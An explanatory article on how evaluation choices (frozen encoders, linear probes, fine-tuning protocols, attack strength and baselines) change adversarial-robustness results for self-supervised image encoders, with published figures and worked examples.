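# How Evaluation Choices Change Robustness Results for Self-Supervised Representations: Linear Probes, Repeated Initialisations and the Worst Attack

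## What is measured: encoders, linear probes and accuracy under attack

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on data without human labels. In computer vision, it usually produces an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Engineers then reuse the encoder for tasks such as recognising objects. Like other neural networks, encoders are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly, often invisibly, to make the system built on the encoder give a wrong answer. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which the answers stay correct under such alterations.

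Researchers disagree about whether encoders trained without labels are more robust than encoders trained with them. Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning*, a practical guide to the field, pointed to evidence that they can be. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, found an advantage for self-supervised encoders on ImageNet, the standard large photograph collection, but the gap narrowed considerably on other datasets when they retrained the whole network for each one. The question is hard to settle partly because an encoder alone does not classify anything, so a robustness figure always depends on the classifier added to the encoder and the attacks chosen to test them.

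### Pretraining without labels

Training without labels needs a pretext task, whose answers come from the data themselves. For text, the network can predict a hidden word from its neighbours. For images, a common method makes two random variants, or views, of the same photograph by cropping, recolouring or blurring it, and trains the network to give both views similar features. If this were the only objective, the network could achieve perfect agreement by outputting the same vector for every image, which would make the features useless. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) therefore splits the objective into a term that rewards agreement and a term that rules out agreement on a constant. The main families of methods differ largely in how they prevent this collapse.

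Contrastive methods do it by comparison with other images. In SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, a batch of N images yields 2N views. The encoder f maps each view x to features h = f(x), and a small extra network g, the projection head, maps those to v = g(h). For two views i and j of the same image the loss is

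ℓᵢⱼ = −log [ exp(sim(vᵢ, vⱼ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(vᵢ, vₖ)/τ) ], with the sum over all k ≠ i,

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Lowering it pulls a view towards its partner and away from the 2(N−1) views of other images, which number 16,382 at a batch size of 8,192. A constant output makes every similarity equal and leaves the loss at log(2N−1), about 9.7 at that batch size, so collapse does not pay.

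Distillation methods such as BYOL use no comparison images. Instead, an online network predicts the output of a target network, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the online network's weights. Qi and Shah (2022), in *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks*, write the BYOL loss as the squared distance between the two outputs after scaling each to unit length. The asymmetry between the two networks keeps the features from collapsing. Decorrelation methods such as Barlow Twins and VICReg, which surveys often classify as canonical correlation analysis, reduce the correlations between feature dimensions so that the dimensions do not all carry the same information. According to *Leveraging Self-Supervised Instance Contrastive Learning for Radar Object Detection* (2024), these methods need neither large batches nor a moving-average network. Masked reconstruction hides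 a large share of an image's patches and trains the network to fill them in, which a constant output cannot do across a varied set of images.

By default, SimCLR's projection head reduces the 2,048 features in h to 128 numbers in v, and pretraining applies the loss to v. Researchers then discard the head and test h, which Balestriero and colleagues note works better for later tasks. Any stability that pretraining enforced in v may therefore not hold to the same extent in h.

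### The linear probe

What remains is f, with 2,048 unnamed outputs, none of which stands for "dog" or "lorry". SimCLR's training distinguished one image from another, and as Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) point out in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, a network with that training cannot directly sort images into classes. It therefore has no classification accuracy, with or without an attacker, until someone adds a classifier and some labels. The usual minimal choice is a linear probe:

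z = W f(x) + b, with predicted class ŷ(x) = the c for which z_c is largest.

Here W is a matrix with one row per class, b has one entry per class, and z holds the class scores, or logits. Training adjusts W and b to lower the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the scores assign to the correct class. The encoder's weights stay fixed, or frozen. With 2,048 features and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the probe has about 2.05 million parameters, compared with 23.5 million in the ResNet-50 encoders (a standard convolutional network) that Çağatan and colleagues tested. Chen and colleagues reported that SimCLR reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet with such a probe.

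Three training procedures recur in the robustness literature. Standard linear fine-tuning (SLF) freezes the encoder and trains the probe on clean images. Adversarial linear fine-tuning (ALF), which Kim and colleagues proposed as robust linear evaluation, also freezes the encoder but trains the probe on attacked images. Adversarial full fine-tuning (AFF) trains the encoder and classifier together on attacked images, so the encoder being tested is no longer the pretrained one. In 2022, Qi and Shah complained that the variety of protocols made published methods hard to compare.

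### Threat models and the upper bound

An attack result means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, define it through a set Δ of allowed changes to the input, usually

Δ = { δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε },

and assume a white-box attacker, who knows the whole model. The number ε is the perturbation budget. With p = ∞ the norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and with p = 2 it is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change. RobustBench fixes ε at 8/255 in the maximum norm for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny images, and at 4/255 for ImageNet. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each colour value by at most 8 levels, which should leave the true class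 unchanged. A change δ in Δ is a successful adversarial perturbation of an image x with true class y if ŷ(x + δ) ≠ y.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images on which no such δ exists. For n images,

RA = (1/n) Σ 1[ ŷ(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in Δ ],

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Nobody computes this directly for a large network. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, and whole-number changes of up to 8 levels already allow as many as 17 to the power of 3,072 variants. The exact problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer.

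An attack A replaces "every δ" with one candidate per image, δ_A(xᵢ), and yields the accuracy under attack

Acc_A = (1/n) Σ 1[ ŷ(xᵢ + δ_A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ ].

If the classifier is right for every δ in Δ, it is right for the one the attack finds. Each term in RA is therefore no larger than the matching term in Acc_A, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy (RA ≤ Acc_A). The two are equal only if the attack succeeds on every image where success is possible. A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable on that image, but a failed attack shows only that one search found no adversarial perturbation, perhaps because of a poor step size or gradient masking, where the model's gradients mislead the attack. Certification methods give lower bounds on robust accuracy, but Croce and colleagues leave them out of the benchmark because those bounds are often far below the true value.

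### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest attack in wide use. With L the cross-entropy of the probe's scores and ∇ₓL its gradient with respect to the pixels, FGSM computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The sign appears because of a linear approximation. Near x, the loss changes by roughly the inner product of ∇ₓL and δ. When no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, that product is largest if every entry equals ε with the sign of the corresponding gradient entry, and the gain is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Thousands of tiny nudges add up this way. Freezing the encoder offers no protection, since freezing fixes the weights while the gradient still passes through them to the image:

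∇ₓL = J(x)ᵀ Wᵀ (p − y),

with J(x) the matrix of derivatives of f at x, p the predicted class probabilities and y here the true class coded as a vector of zeros and a single one. Since W sits in the formula, a different probe on the same encoder produces a different attack. (Some attacks do without the probe and the labels and push the encoder's features directly; these are embedding attacks.)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a smaller step of size α and measures the gradient afresh each time:

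xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ)) ).

The projection Π changes any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε to the nearest allowed value. Suppose an image has three pixel values, 100, 180 and 50, the budget is 8 levels, and the gradient is (0.8, −0.1, 0.3). FGSM gives 108, 172 and 58 in one step. For simplicity, PGD starts here at the image itself rather than at the usual random point nearby. With α = 5, its first step gives 105, 175 and 55. If the gradient there is (0.6, 0.2, 0.1), the sign for the middle pixel has flipped, so the second step gives 110, 180 and 60, which the projection reduces to 108, 180 and 58. PGD therefore returns the middle pixel to its original value, while FGSM, which uses only the first gradient, leaves it 8 levels lower.

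How much repeating the attack step matters depends on the budget. Çağatan and colleagues ran both attacks on seven self-supervised encoders and one supervised encoder on ImageNet. At the larger of their two maximum-norm budgets, FGSM left between 5.7% and 18.1% of images correctly classified, while PGD with 40 steps left between 0.14% and 1.2%. For some models, using FGSM alone would have overstated robustness more than tenfold. At the smaller budget the order sometimes reversed. The SimCLR encoder classified 24.3% of images correctly under FGSM and 26.8% under 40-step PGD, so more computation does not guarantee a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. Their supplement gives the two budgets as 1 and 0.25 without a unit, so comparing these percentages with results at 4/255 is risky. Evaluators now commonly run a fixed set of attacks, such as the four in AutoAttack.

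Benchmarks of common corruptions test resistance to ordinary image damage, which the measures above do not. They apply types of degradation that can occur naturally, at several severities, and average the accuracy over all of them. The distortions are usually visible, and no attacker searches for the one that hurts a given model most. The result is therefore an average-case measure, and a good score puts no bound on robust accuracy as defined above.

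### Ordinary and adversarially pretrained encoders

An ordinary encoder is not exposed to attacks during pretraining, and its accuracy usually collapses at the standard attack budgets. Adversarial pretraining builds attacks into the pretext task. RoCL, the method of Kim and colleagues, has no labels to attack, so it perturbs a view to maximise the contrastive loss, which makes the view look like some other image to the network. The network then learns to bring the perturbed view back towards its partners. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same type, under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

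| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ordinary training | 92.82 | 0.00 |
| SimCLR, probe trained on clean images (SLF) | 91.25 | 0.63 |
| RoCL, probe trained on clean images (SLF) | 83.71 | 40.27 |
| RoCL, probe trained on attacked images (ALF) | 80.43 | 47.69 |
| Supervised adversarial training | 81.63 | 44.50 |

RoCL's accuracy under attack fell only from 40.27% to 39.74% when the number of PGD steps rose to 100, which suggests that the first figure did not depend on stopping the attack too early, though other kinds of attack might still lower it. Later methods did better, and Qi and Shah list 51.00% for one of them, AdvCL, also with a probe trained on clean images.

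The first two rows, which bear on the dispute over self-supervision, both show ordinary encoders. The self-supervised one is ahead by 0.63 percentage points, or 63 of the 10,000 test images, but at this budget both accuracies are too close to zero for a useful comparison. Separating ordinary encoders requires a smaller budget or a weaker attack, and the ranking may then depend on how much smaller or weaker it is.

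Claims that an ordinary encoder escapes the collapse call for a close look at the attack used. Yagoda and colleagues reported in 2025 that a classifier on a frozen diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, was nearly as robust as adversarially trained models. But their method adds random noise at test time, which makes gradient attacks less effective. RobustBench excludes randomised classifiers for this reason. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) held the noise fixed, attacked a linear probe on diffusion features for CIFAR-10, and found that the features still needed robust training to be competitive.

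### The protocol as a procedure

Put together, the measurement is a set of nested loops. The comments name the decision that the evaluator takes at each point.

```
for s in encoder_seeds:                    # how many pretraining runs?
    f = pretrain(images, seed=s)           # which objective, data, ordinary or adversarial?
    remove projection head; freeze f       # which layer supplies the features?
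    for r in probe_seeds:                  # how many probes per encoder?
        W, b = train_probe(f, labelled_images, seed=r)


# clean (SLF) or attacked (ALF) inputs?
        for A in attacks:                  # which attacks, norm, ε, steps?
            for (x, y) in test_images:
                x_adv = A(x, y, f, W, b)   # attack the classifier or the features?
                ok[s, r, A, x] = (prediction(W f(x_adv) + b) == y)
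report combine(ok)                         # mean or minimum, over what, in which order?
```

A seed fixes the random starting weights of a training run (its initialisation) and usually also the order of the data and the random image variants. Encoder seeds and probe seeds are separate sources of variation. For every combination of dataset, network and loss, *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) trains five probes on each of four encoders, 20 in total, and averages the five results within each encoder. It measures clean accuracy only, and holds back 20% of the labelled training images for choosing settings so that the test images play no part in the choice.

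Adding three attacks to that design would produce 60 accuracies, which the evaluator must reduce to one or two published numbers. For a single encoder and probe, the evaluator can report either the lowest single-attack accuracy or the per-example worst case, which is the share of images classified correctly under all three attacks. The per-example worst case is never higher and gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. Calculating it requires the result for each image under each attack, so it can't be recovered if a study stored only the 60 accuracies.

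## Freezing the encoder: what it controls for and what it hides

If two frozen encoders have the same architecture and the evaluator trains both probes in the same way, a difference in accuracy under attack must come from pretraining or chance. Adversarial full fine-tuning (AFF) lacks this control because it continues training the encoder. Published results include several cases where the two protocols rank the same pair of encoders in opposite orders.

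### What has to stay fixed

Evaluators who freeze the encoder still have to choose which layer to probe, and that choice can change the measured accuracy. In *ProFeAT*, Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024) trained a network without labels to imitate a SimCLR encoder on CIFAR-100, applying the training loss after a projection head. A linear probe reached 73.14% clean accuracy on the features before the head and 64.67% on the head's output. Two evaluators could therefore both report "a linear probe on the frozen encoder" for the same network and differ by more than 8 points in clean accuracy.

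Batch normalisation can change an encoder even when its weights are frozen, which is easier to overlook. A batch-normalisation layer subtracts a mean from each channel, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. During training, the mean and deviation come from the current batch, and the layer keeps running averages of both to use at test time. These averages are not trainable weights, and common software keeps updating them unless the evaluator switches the encoder to test mode. Training a probe on attacked images would then shift the averages towards the statistics of those images.

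*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows how much can depend on these layers. Its method, ACL, adds two contrastive losses, one for a pair of clean views and one for a pair of attacked views. Both pairs pass through the same convolutional weights, but each has its own batch-normalisation parameters because clean and attacked images produce different feature statistics. After pretraining, the evaluator has to choose one of the two sets of parameters. The results below are for CIFAR-10, with identical convolutional weights in every row.

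| Batch-normalisation set | Probe trained on | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean images (SLF) | 91.02 | 0.20 |
| Clean | attacked images (ALF) | 82.63 | 0.28 |
| Attacked | clean images (SLF) | 79.76 | 30.31 |
| Attacked | attacked images (ALF) | 74.22 | 44.22 |

With the clean set, even a probe trained on attacked images fails almost completely. After full fine-tuning, the choice of set hardly matters (52.36% with the clean set and 52.82% with the attacked set), presumably because fine-tuning also adjusts those layers.

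### Three questions about one encoder

With ℓ the cross-entropy and Δ the set of allowed changes, the three training procedures solve different problems:

- SLF: minimise over W and b the average of ℓ(W f(x) + b, y).
- ALF: minimise over W and b the average of max over δ in Δ of ℓ(W f(x + δ) + b, y).
- AFF: minimise over W, b and the weights of f the same worst-case average.

SLF tests whether a linear probe trained without attacks inherits robustness from the encoder. ALF tests whether any linear probe on the encoder's features can be robust. AFF tests whether the encoder's weights are a good starting point for supervised adversarial training.

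A small example shows how the first two can differ. Suppose an encoder has two features that separate two classes. The classes lie at +2 and −2 on the first feature, which an attacker can shift by 3, and at +0.5 and −0.5 on the second, which the attacker can shift by 0.1. Training on clean images gives the first feature four times the weight of the second because it separates the classes more widely. An image of the positive class then scores 4 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 8.5, but the attacker can subtract 4 × 3 + 1 × 0.1 = 12.1, which flips the prediction. Training on attacked images moves all the weight to the second feature, where the score is 0.5 and the attacker can subtract only 0.1. Accuracy under attack rises from 0% to 100% with the same encoder. If the attacker could push both features across the boundary, no linear probe would help and the encoder would have to change.

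Adversarial linear fine-tuning (ALF) can reach any probe that standard linear fine-tuning (SLF) can, and adversarial full fine-tuning (AFF) can reach any solution that uses a frozen encoder. With perfect optimisation, the worst-case loss on the training images therefore cannot rise from SLF to ALF or from ALF to AFF. Accuracy on test images can still fall. In the ResNet-18 experiments of Kim and colleagues, RoCL had 47.69% accuracy under attack with ALF but only 40.77% with AFF. On the larger ResNet-50, it had 45.33% with ALF and 50.60% with AFF.

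ALF also fits the probe to one kind of attack, so an ALF score is best read as measuring robustness under one threat model. Kim and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 probe on maximum-norm attacks, which raised accuracy against those attacks but slightly lowered it against changes with a limited sum of absolute values (the ℓ₁ norm). At the smaller of the two ℓ₁ budgets, accuracy fell from 79.21% with SLF to 77.31% with ALF.

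### The same methods under one set-up

Figures from separate papers are a poor basis for ranking methods. In the papers that introduced them, RoCL beats ACL with a frozen encoder by 10.0 points under SLF and 3.5 points under ALF. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested both methods and found the opposite, with ACL scoring 42.87% to RoCL's 39.54% under SLF and 45.40% to 43.11% under ALF. ACL's SLF score differs by 12.6 points between its original paper and this one. Differences in the probe's training schedule, the pretrained weights or the handling of batch normalisation could each produce that gap, but it is unclear which did.

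The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD and under AutoAttack, the stronger test, both at a budget of 8/255. The first five rows come from Fan and colleagues. The last comes from *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which adopted the same fine-tuning settings. AP-DPE is an adversarial version of older pretext tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles and predicting rotations.

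| Pretraining | SLF, PGD | ALF, PGD | AFF, PGD | SLF, AutoAttack | AFF, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 44.40 | 46.75 | 49.89 | 42.22 | 46.19 |
| AP-DPE | 18.22 | – | 51.52 | 16.07 | 48.13 |
| RoCL | 39.54 | 43.11 | 51.35 | 28.38 | 47.88 |
| ACL | 42.87 | 45.40 | 52.82 | 39.13 | 49.27 |
| AdvCL | 50.45 | 52.01 | 52.77 | 42.57 | 49.77 |
| DeACL | 53.95 | – | 54.18 | 45.31 | 50.39 |

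(For RoCL under SLF and AutoAttack, Zhang and colleagues print 23.38 where Fan and colleagues have 28.38. The neighbouring figures agree, so this is probably a copying error, and Addepalli and colleagues repeat it.)

Fan and colleagues designed AdvCL to produce an encoder that stays robust under SLF, the probe that takes the least compute. It succeeded under PGD, where its SLF score of 50.45% beat the best ALF score among the competitors they tested (46.75%). RoCL and ACL attack images that random cropping and recolouring have already altered, while AdvCL attacks the original image and uses the result as an additional view. In the paper's ablations, attacking one altered view gave 42.12% and attacking the original gave 50.19%, so most of the gain came from making the attack in pretraining resemble the one in testing. AdvCL also trains on artificial labels, obtained by clustering another encoder's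 features, and leaving these out lowered the score by about 1.6 points. The other encoder was a SimCLR model pretrained on ImageNet, but one pretrained on CIFAR-10 alone did nearly as well (50.10%), so the extra data explain little of the result.

AutoAttack shrinks the achievement. Under SLF, AdvCL leads supervised adversarial training by 6.05 points with PGD and by 0.35 points with AutoAttack.

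### Rankings that reverse when the encoder is unfrozen

AP-DPE shows the largest reversal. It is 26 points behind supervised adversarial training with a frozen encoder and a clean probe (SLF), but 1.6 points ahead after full fine-tuning (AFF). The gaps are almost the same under AutoAttack (26 points behind, 1.9 ahead), so a weak attack cannot explain the reversal. RoCL and ACL also move from behind the supervised encoder to ahead of it. Overall, three of the five self-supervised methods do worse than supervised pretraining in the SLF columns, but all five do better in the AFF columns.

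Full fine-tuning also shrinks the differences between encoders. Under PGD, the best and worst encoders in the table are 35.7 points apart with SLF and 4.3 points apart with AFF. DeACL's lead over ACL falls from 11.1 points to 1.4, and AdvCL's lead of 7.6 points over ACL disappears.

Jiang and colleagues help to explain the compression by running the same adversarial fine-tuning from different starting weights. Random weights led to 49.36% accuracy under attack, an ordinary SimCLR encoder to 49.97%, and ACL to 52.82%. Fine-tuning alone can thus produce most of the final score, and the SimCLR encoder, which has almost no accuracy under attack when frozen, ends up less than 3 points behind ACL. Pretraining mainly speeds up fine-tuning. The ACL model reached 47.38% on held-out images after one epoch (one pass through the training data), a level that the randomly initialised network needed 74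 more epochs to reach. The apparent benefit of pretraining would therefore shrink as the fine-tuning run gets longer.

Addepalli and colleagues exclude AFF from their main evaluation because it changes the pretrained network a great deal and because the outcome depends on the number of epochs, the learning rate and the weight given to robustness. They think adversarial contrastive pretraining does well with full fine-tuning but poorly under a frozen probe because its representations are weak. Their position is reasonable if the representation is the product. But for an engineer who intends to fine-tune anyway, the AFF columns report the relevant results, and in those AP-DPE's weights were a better starting point than the supervised ones.

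Unfreezing sometimes favours the supervised encoder. Fan and colleagues also pretrained on CIFAR-10 and then trained the classifier on STL-10, another image collection. Under AutoAttack, ACL led the supervised encoder by 3.0 points when frozen and trailed it by 0.6 points after full fine-tuning. Unfreezing can also widen a gap. When Addepalli and colleagues tested their method, ProFeAT, in a similar transfer to STL-10 with a larger network, its lead over a supervised encoder grew from 1.2 points when frozen to 3.3 points after fine-tuning, although they used different attacks for the two measurements.

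Moving DeACL from SLF to AFF on CIFAR-100 lowered its accuracy under PGD from 30.74% to 29.65% but raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 20.34% to 25.48%. The AutoAttack result is the better guide because it gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy, and it suggests that fine-tuning helped.

### Pretraining recipes and supervised competitors

A frozen encoder controls for what happens after pretraining but leaves the recipe of pretraining itself uncontrolled. DeACL illustrates the problem. Zhang and colleagues split the task into two stages. They first train an ordinary SimCLR encoder, which assigns each image x a target vector z. They then train a second encoder f with the loss

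L = −cos(f(x), z) − 2 cos(f(x′), f(x)),

where x′ is an attacked version of x. The first term keeps the second encoder's features close to the target, and the other term keeps them still under attack. Pretraining took 0.45 GPU-days, compared with 2.65 for ACL and 12.60 for AdvCL.

Because DeACL separates the stages, the settings of the second stage can be chosen freely. Its results depended heavily on one of them, weight decay, which penalises large weights. With a value of 10⁻⁶, which RoCL and ACL use in pretraining, DeACL reached 34.77% under SLF and AutoAttack, and with 5 × 10⁻⁴ it reached 45.31%. That difference of 10.5 points is larger than DeACL's 6.2-point lead over ACL. ACL might not gain as much from the same change, since contrastive pretraining may need a low value. Even so, a gap between two frozen encoders is evidence about their whole training procedures, not about the self-supervised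 objective alone.

The supervised baseline needs the same scrutiny. Addepalli and colleagues compared self-supervised encoders with TRADES, a form of supervised adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's predictions on clean and attacked images. They also froze the TRADES encoder and gave it a new clean probe, so that every encoder had the same kind of classifier. Their own method, ProFeAT, adds a projection head to DeACL, which lets the second encoder's features differ from those of the first. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on clean images, then under AutoAttack. WideResNet-34-10 has about 46 million parameters, roughly four times as many as ResNet-18.

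| Network and dataset | TRADES (supervised) | DeACL | ProFeAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.74 / 47.60 | 80.05 / 48.15 | 81.68 / 47.02 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 59.07 / 23.14 | 51.53 / 21.91 | 53.47 / 22.61 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 85.50 / 51.59 | 83.83 / 48.85 | 87.62 / 51.95 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 59.87 / 25.72 | 52.92 / 23.82 | 61.08 / 26.81 |

On the small network, the supervised encoder has the best clean accuracy on both datasets, and no method leads it by more than 0.6 points under attack. On the large network, ProFeAT leads on every measure, but its lead under attack on CIFAR-10 is only 0.36 points. ProFeAT's score there had a standard deviation of 0.19 over three reruns, and the table gives no spread for TRADES, so this is close to a tie. The 1.09-point lead on CIFAR-100 is clearer.

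DeACL scores 48.15% here and 45.31% in the original paper, because Addepalli and colleagues reran it with a different first-stage encoder. The supervised baseline varies even more, from 42.22% under SLF and AutoAttack for the supervised encoder of Fan and colleagues to 47.60% for the TRADES encoder, also a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AdvCL, at 42.57%, scores slightly higher than Fan and colleagues' encoder but 5 points lower than the TRADES encoder. A claim that self-supervised pretraining matches supervised adversarial training should therefore name the supervised method.

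The more recent comparison by Çağatan and colleagues does not settle this contest, because it concerns ordinary encoders.

### A robust probe on an ordinary encoder

Strong evidence suggests that ALF cannot find enough stable features to make a classifier robust when the encoder was pretrained without attacks. Hua, Gu and colleagues, in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (CVPR computer-vision conference, 2024), trained linear probes on attacked images on top of frozen ImageNet encoders. With ordinary pretraining, accuracy under 10-step PGD stayed below 5% on CIFAR-10 and on Caltech-256, a collection of everyday objects, for both transformer architectures tested. Using CLIP, an encoder pretrained on a much larger dataset, did not solve the problem either. Addepalli and colleagues report 0% for a similar test on CIFAR-100, and the clean batch-normalisation set of ACL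 behaved the same way. In terms of the earlier example, the attacker can change every feature that carries enough information about the class.

The weakness is visible without a classifier. In *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime*, Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021) used an ordinary BYOL encoder to retrieve the images nearest to a picture of an airplane. The original picture retrieved images that resembled it, but a seemingly identical attacked copy retrieved animals. This single example doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, but it shows that an attack can move an image in feature space, and a linear probe would have to classify the image from those changed features.

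Their remedy, BYORL, adds the attack to pretraining. PGD perturbs the online network's input to push its prediction away from the target network's output, and training then brings the two back together. On CIFAR-10, with a Euclidean budget of 128/255, a linear classifier on the frozen features reached 75.50% robust accuracy with 1% of the labels, which is 500 images. With all labels and additional unlabelled images it reached 77.61%, compared with 72.91% for the best earlier result. Gowal and colleagues stress that the classifier can be robust without being trained on attacks. Freezing the encoder is therefore useful beyond evaluation, because learning a few thousand probe weights from 500 labels is far easier than adversarially training a whole network on them. The 2026 work on diffusion features described earlier also supports this view.

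### Starting full fine-tuning from a trained probe

ALF and AFF are usually alternatives, but they can also be used in sequence. Hua and colleagues' robust linear initialisation freezes an adversarially pretrained encoder, trains a linear probe on attacked images, then uses that probe as the starting classifier for adversarial fine-tuning. Compared with a random starting classifier, this raised clean accuracy by 3.88 points and accuracy under PGD by 2.44 points on average over five datasets.

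A likely explanation is that the gradient reaching the features, given earlier as Wᵀ(p − y), depends on W. If W is random, the first updates push the encoder in directions that have little to do with the classes and may damage features that were already robust. A trained W starts with smaller errors and better directions. Jiang and colleagues instead avoided the random first push by starting W at zero, so that the first gradient of the classification loss does not reach the encoder.

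Changing the starting classifier raised accuracy under attack by 2.4 points, while the AFF results in the table of six pretraining methods span 4.3 points in total. The two numbers are only roughly comparable because the experiments used different networks and datasets, but an AFF ranking with small gaps means little unless every encoder starts with the same kind of classifier.

Hua and colleagues also estimated how much each stage contributed to the final robustness by fine-tuning the same robust encoders with and without attacks. For the Swin transformer on Caltech-256, adversarial training during fine-tuning accounted for 99% of the final robustness when they updated the whole network and 13% when they updated only the probe. Robust pretraining still helped when they updated the whole network, since full fine-tuning did better from a robust encoder than from an ordinary one. The share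 was 99% because full fine-tuning on clean images destroyed nearly all of the encoder's initial robustness. Addepalli and colleagues saw the same loss on CIFAR-100, where ordinary full fine-tuning reduced an adversarially trained model's robustness to 0%.

### When a frozen score misleads

That loss is the main practical objection to the frozen protocol. Many engineers fine-tune the encoders they download, often without attacks, and an encoder may then lose its robustness even if its SLF score was high. If they fine-tune with attacks, the score can underestimate the final robustness, as with AP-DPE.

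A linear probe can also miss information that is present in the features but not linearly readable. Addepalli and colleagues tested this by replacing the probe with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns an image the most common class among the ten training images with the closest features. On CIFAR-100 with the larger network, DeACL's clean accuracy rose from 52.90% with the linear probe to 56.82% with nearest neighbours, while ProFeAT's fell from 61.05% to 58.09%. The gap between the two encoders shrank from more than 8 points to 1.3. Much of ProFeAT's clean advantage therefore comes from how its features are arranged.

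Using a more flexible classifier can itself change the measured robustness. Replacing the linear probe with a two-layer network raised DeACL's clean accuracy by about 2 points but lowered its accuracy under attack from 24.66% to 22.04%. A nearest-neighbour classifier scored 31.26% under attack, but Addepalli and colleagues warn that this figure is too high because the attack targeted the linear probe.

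The case for freezing the encoder remains strong when the question is about representations, and freezing also saves compute. A linear probe on a ResNet-18 for ten classes has 5,130 parameters, compared with about 11 million in the encoder. Under SLF without random image variants, the evaluator can compute the features once and reuse them. ALF saves less because each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the frozen encoder.

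A frozen encoder with random weights is a useful control for either kind of probe, because the probe learns something from the labels whatever the encoder. The evaluator skips pretraining, keeps the same architecture, layer and probe training recipe, and repeats the test with several initialisations. An untrained network has no suitable batch-normalisation averages, so the evaluator first computes them with a pass over the training images. None of the frozen results tabulated above includes this control. Jiang and colleagues' random-initialisation baseline is different because they trained the whole network.

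The random-encoder control matters because features can be stable without carrying any information about the image. Gowal and colleagues point out that an encoder that outputs a constant is a perfect defence, since no attack can change its output. A probe on top of it assigns every image to the same class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so this classifier has a robust accuracy of exactly 10%, compared with 0.63% for the frozen SimCLR encoder. It also keeps 100% of its clean accuracy under attack, so it would come first in any ranking by the share of accuracy retained. A random encoder may fall anywhere between this extreme and an ordinary trained encoder, so the comparison should report both its clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

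## How the linear classifier itself changes the score

Freezing the encoder fixes how far an attack can move an image's features. The probe sets the boundaries between classes, so whether that movement changes the prediction depends on the probe. Two probes on the same encoder can have the same clean accuracy but different robust accuracy.

### The margin condition

Take an image x that the probe assigns to class y, and write w_j for the row of W that belongs to class j. An attack moves the features by d = f(x + δ) − f(x). The lead of class y over another class j is z_y − z_j, and the attack changes it by (w_y − w_j)·d. The biases cancel because the attack does not alter them. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so the lead shrinks by at most ‖w_y − w_j‖ · ‖d‖. Class y therefore stays ahead of every other class as long as

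‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ < r(x), where r(x) = min over j ≠ y of (z_y − z_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖.

The smallest displacement that threatens a prediction can be towards a class that scores lower than the runner-up. Suppose the predicted class leads the runner-up, class j, by 2, and the weight difference has norm 4. Any displacement shorter than 2/4 = 0.5 then leaves the predicted class ahead of j. If the lead over a third class is 3 but the weight difference has norm 10, the limit for that class is only 3/10 = 0.3, so r(x) is 0.3.

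r(x) is the distance in feature space from the image to the nearest decision boundary. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Raj and colleagues, 2022) proves the condition for probes without a bias. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a displacement longer than r(x) may run parallel to the boundary and leave the prediction unchanged.

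Two probes with equal clean accuracy can have different values of r(x). Suppose an encoder has two features, with one class at (1, 1) and the other at (−1, −1), and an attacker can move the features by 1.2 in any direction. A probe that adds the two features has its boundary √2, or about 1.41, from each class. A probe that uses only the first feature has its boundary 1 from each class. Both probes classify every clean image correctly, but under attack the first keeps 100% accuracy and the second falls to 0%.

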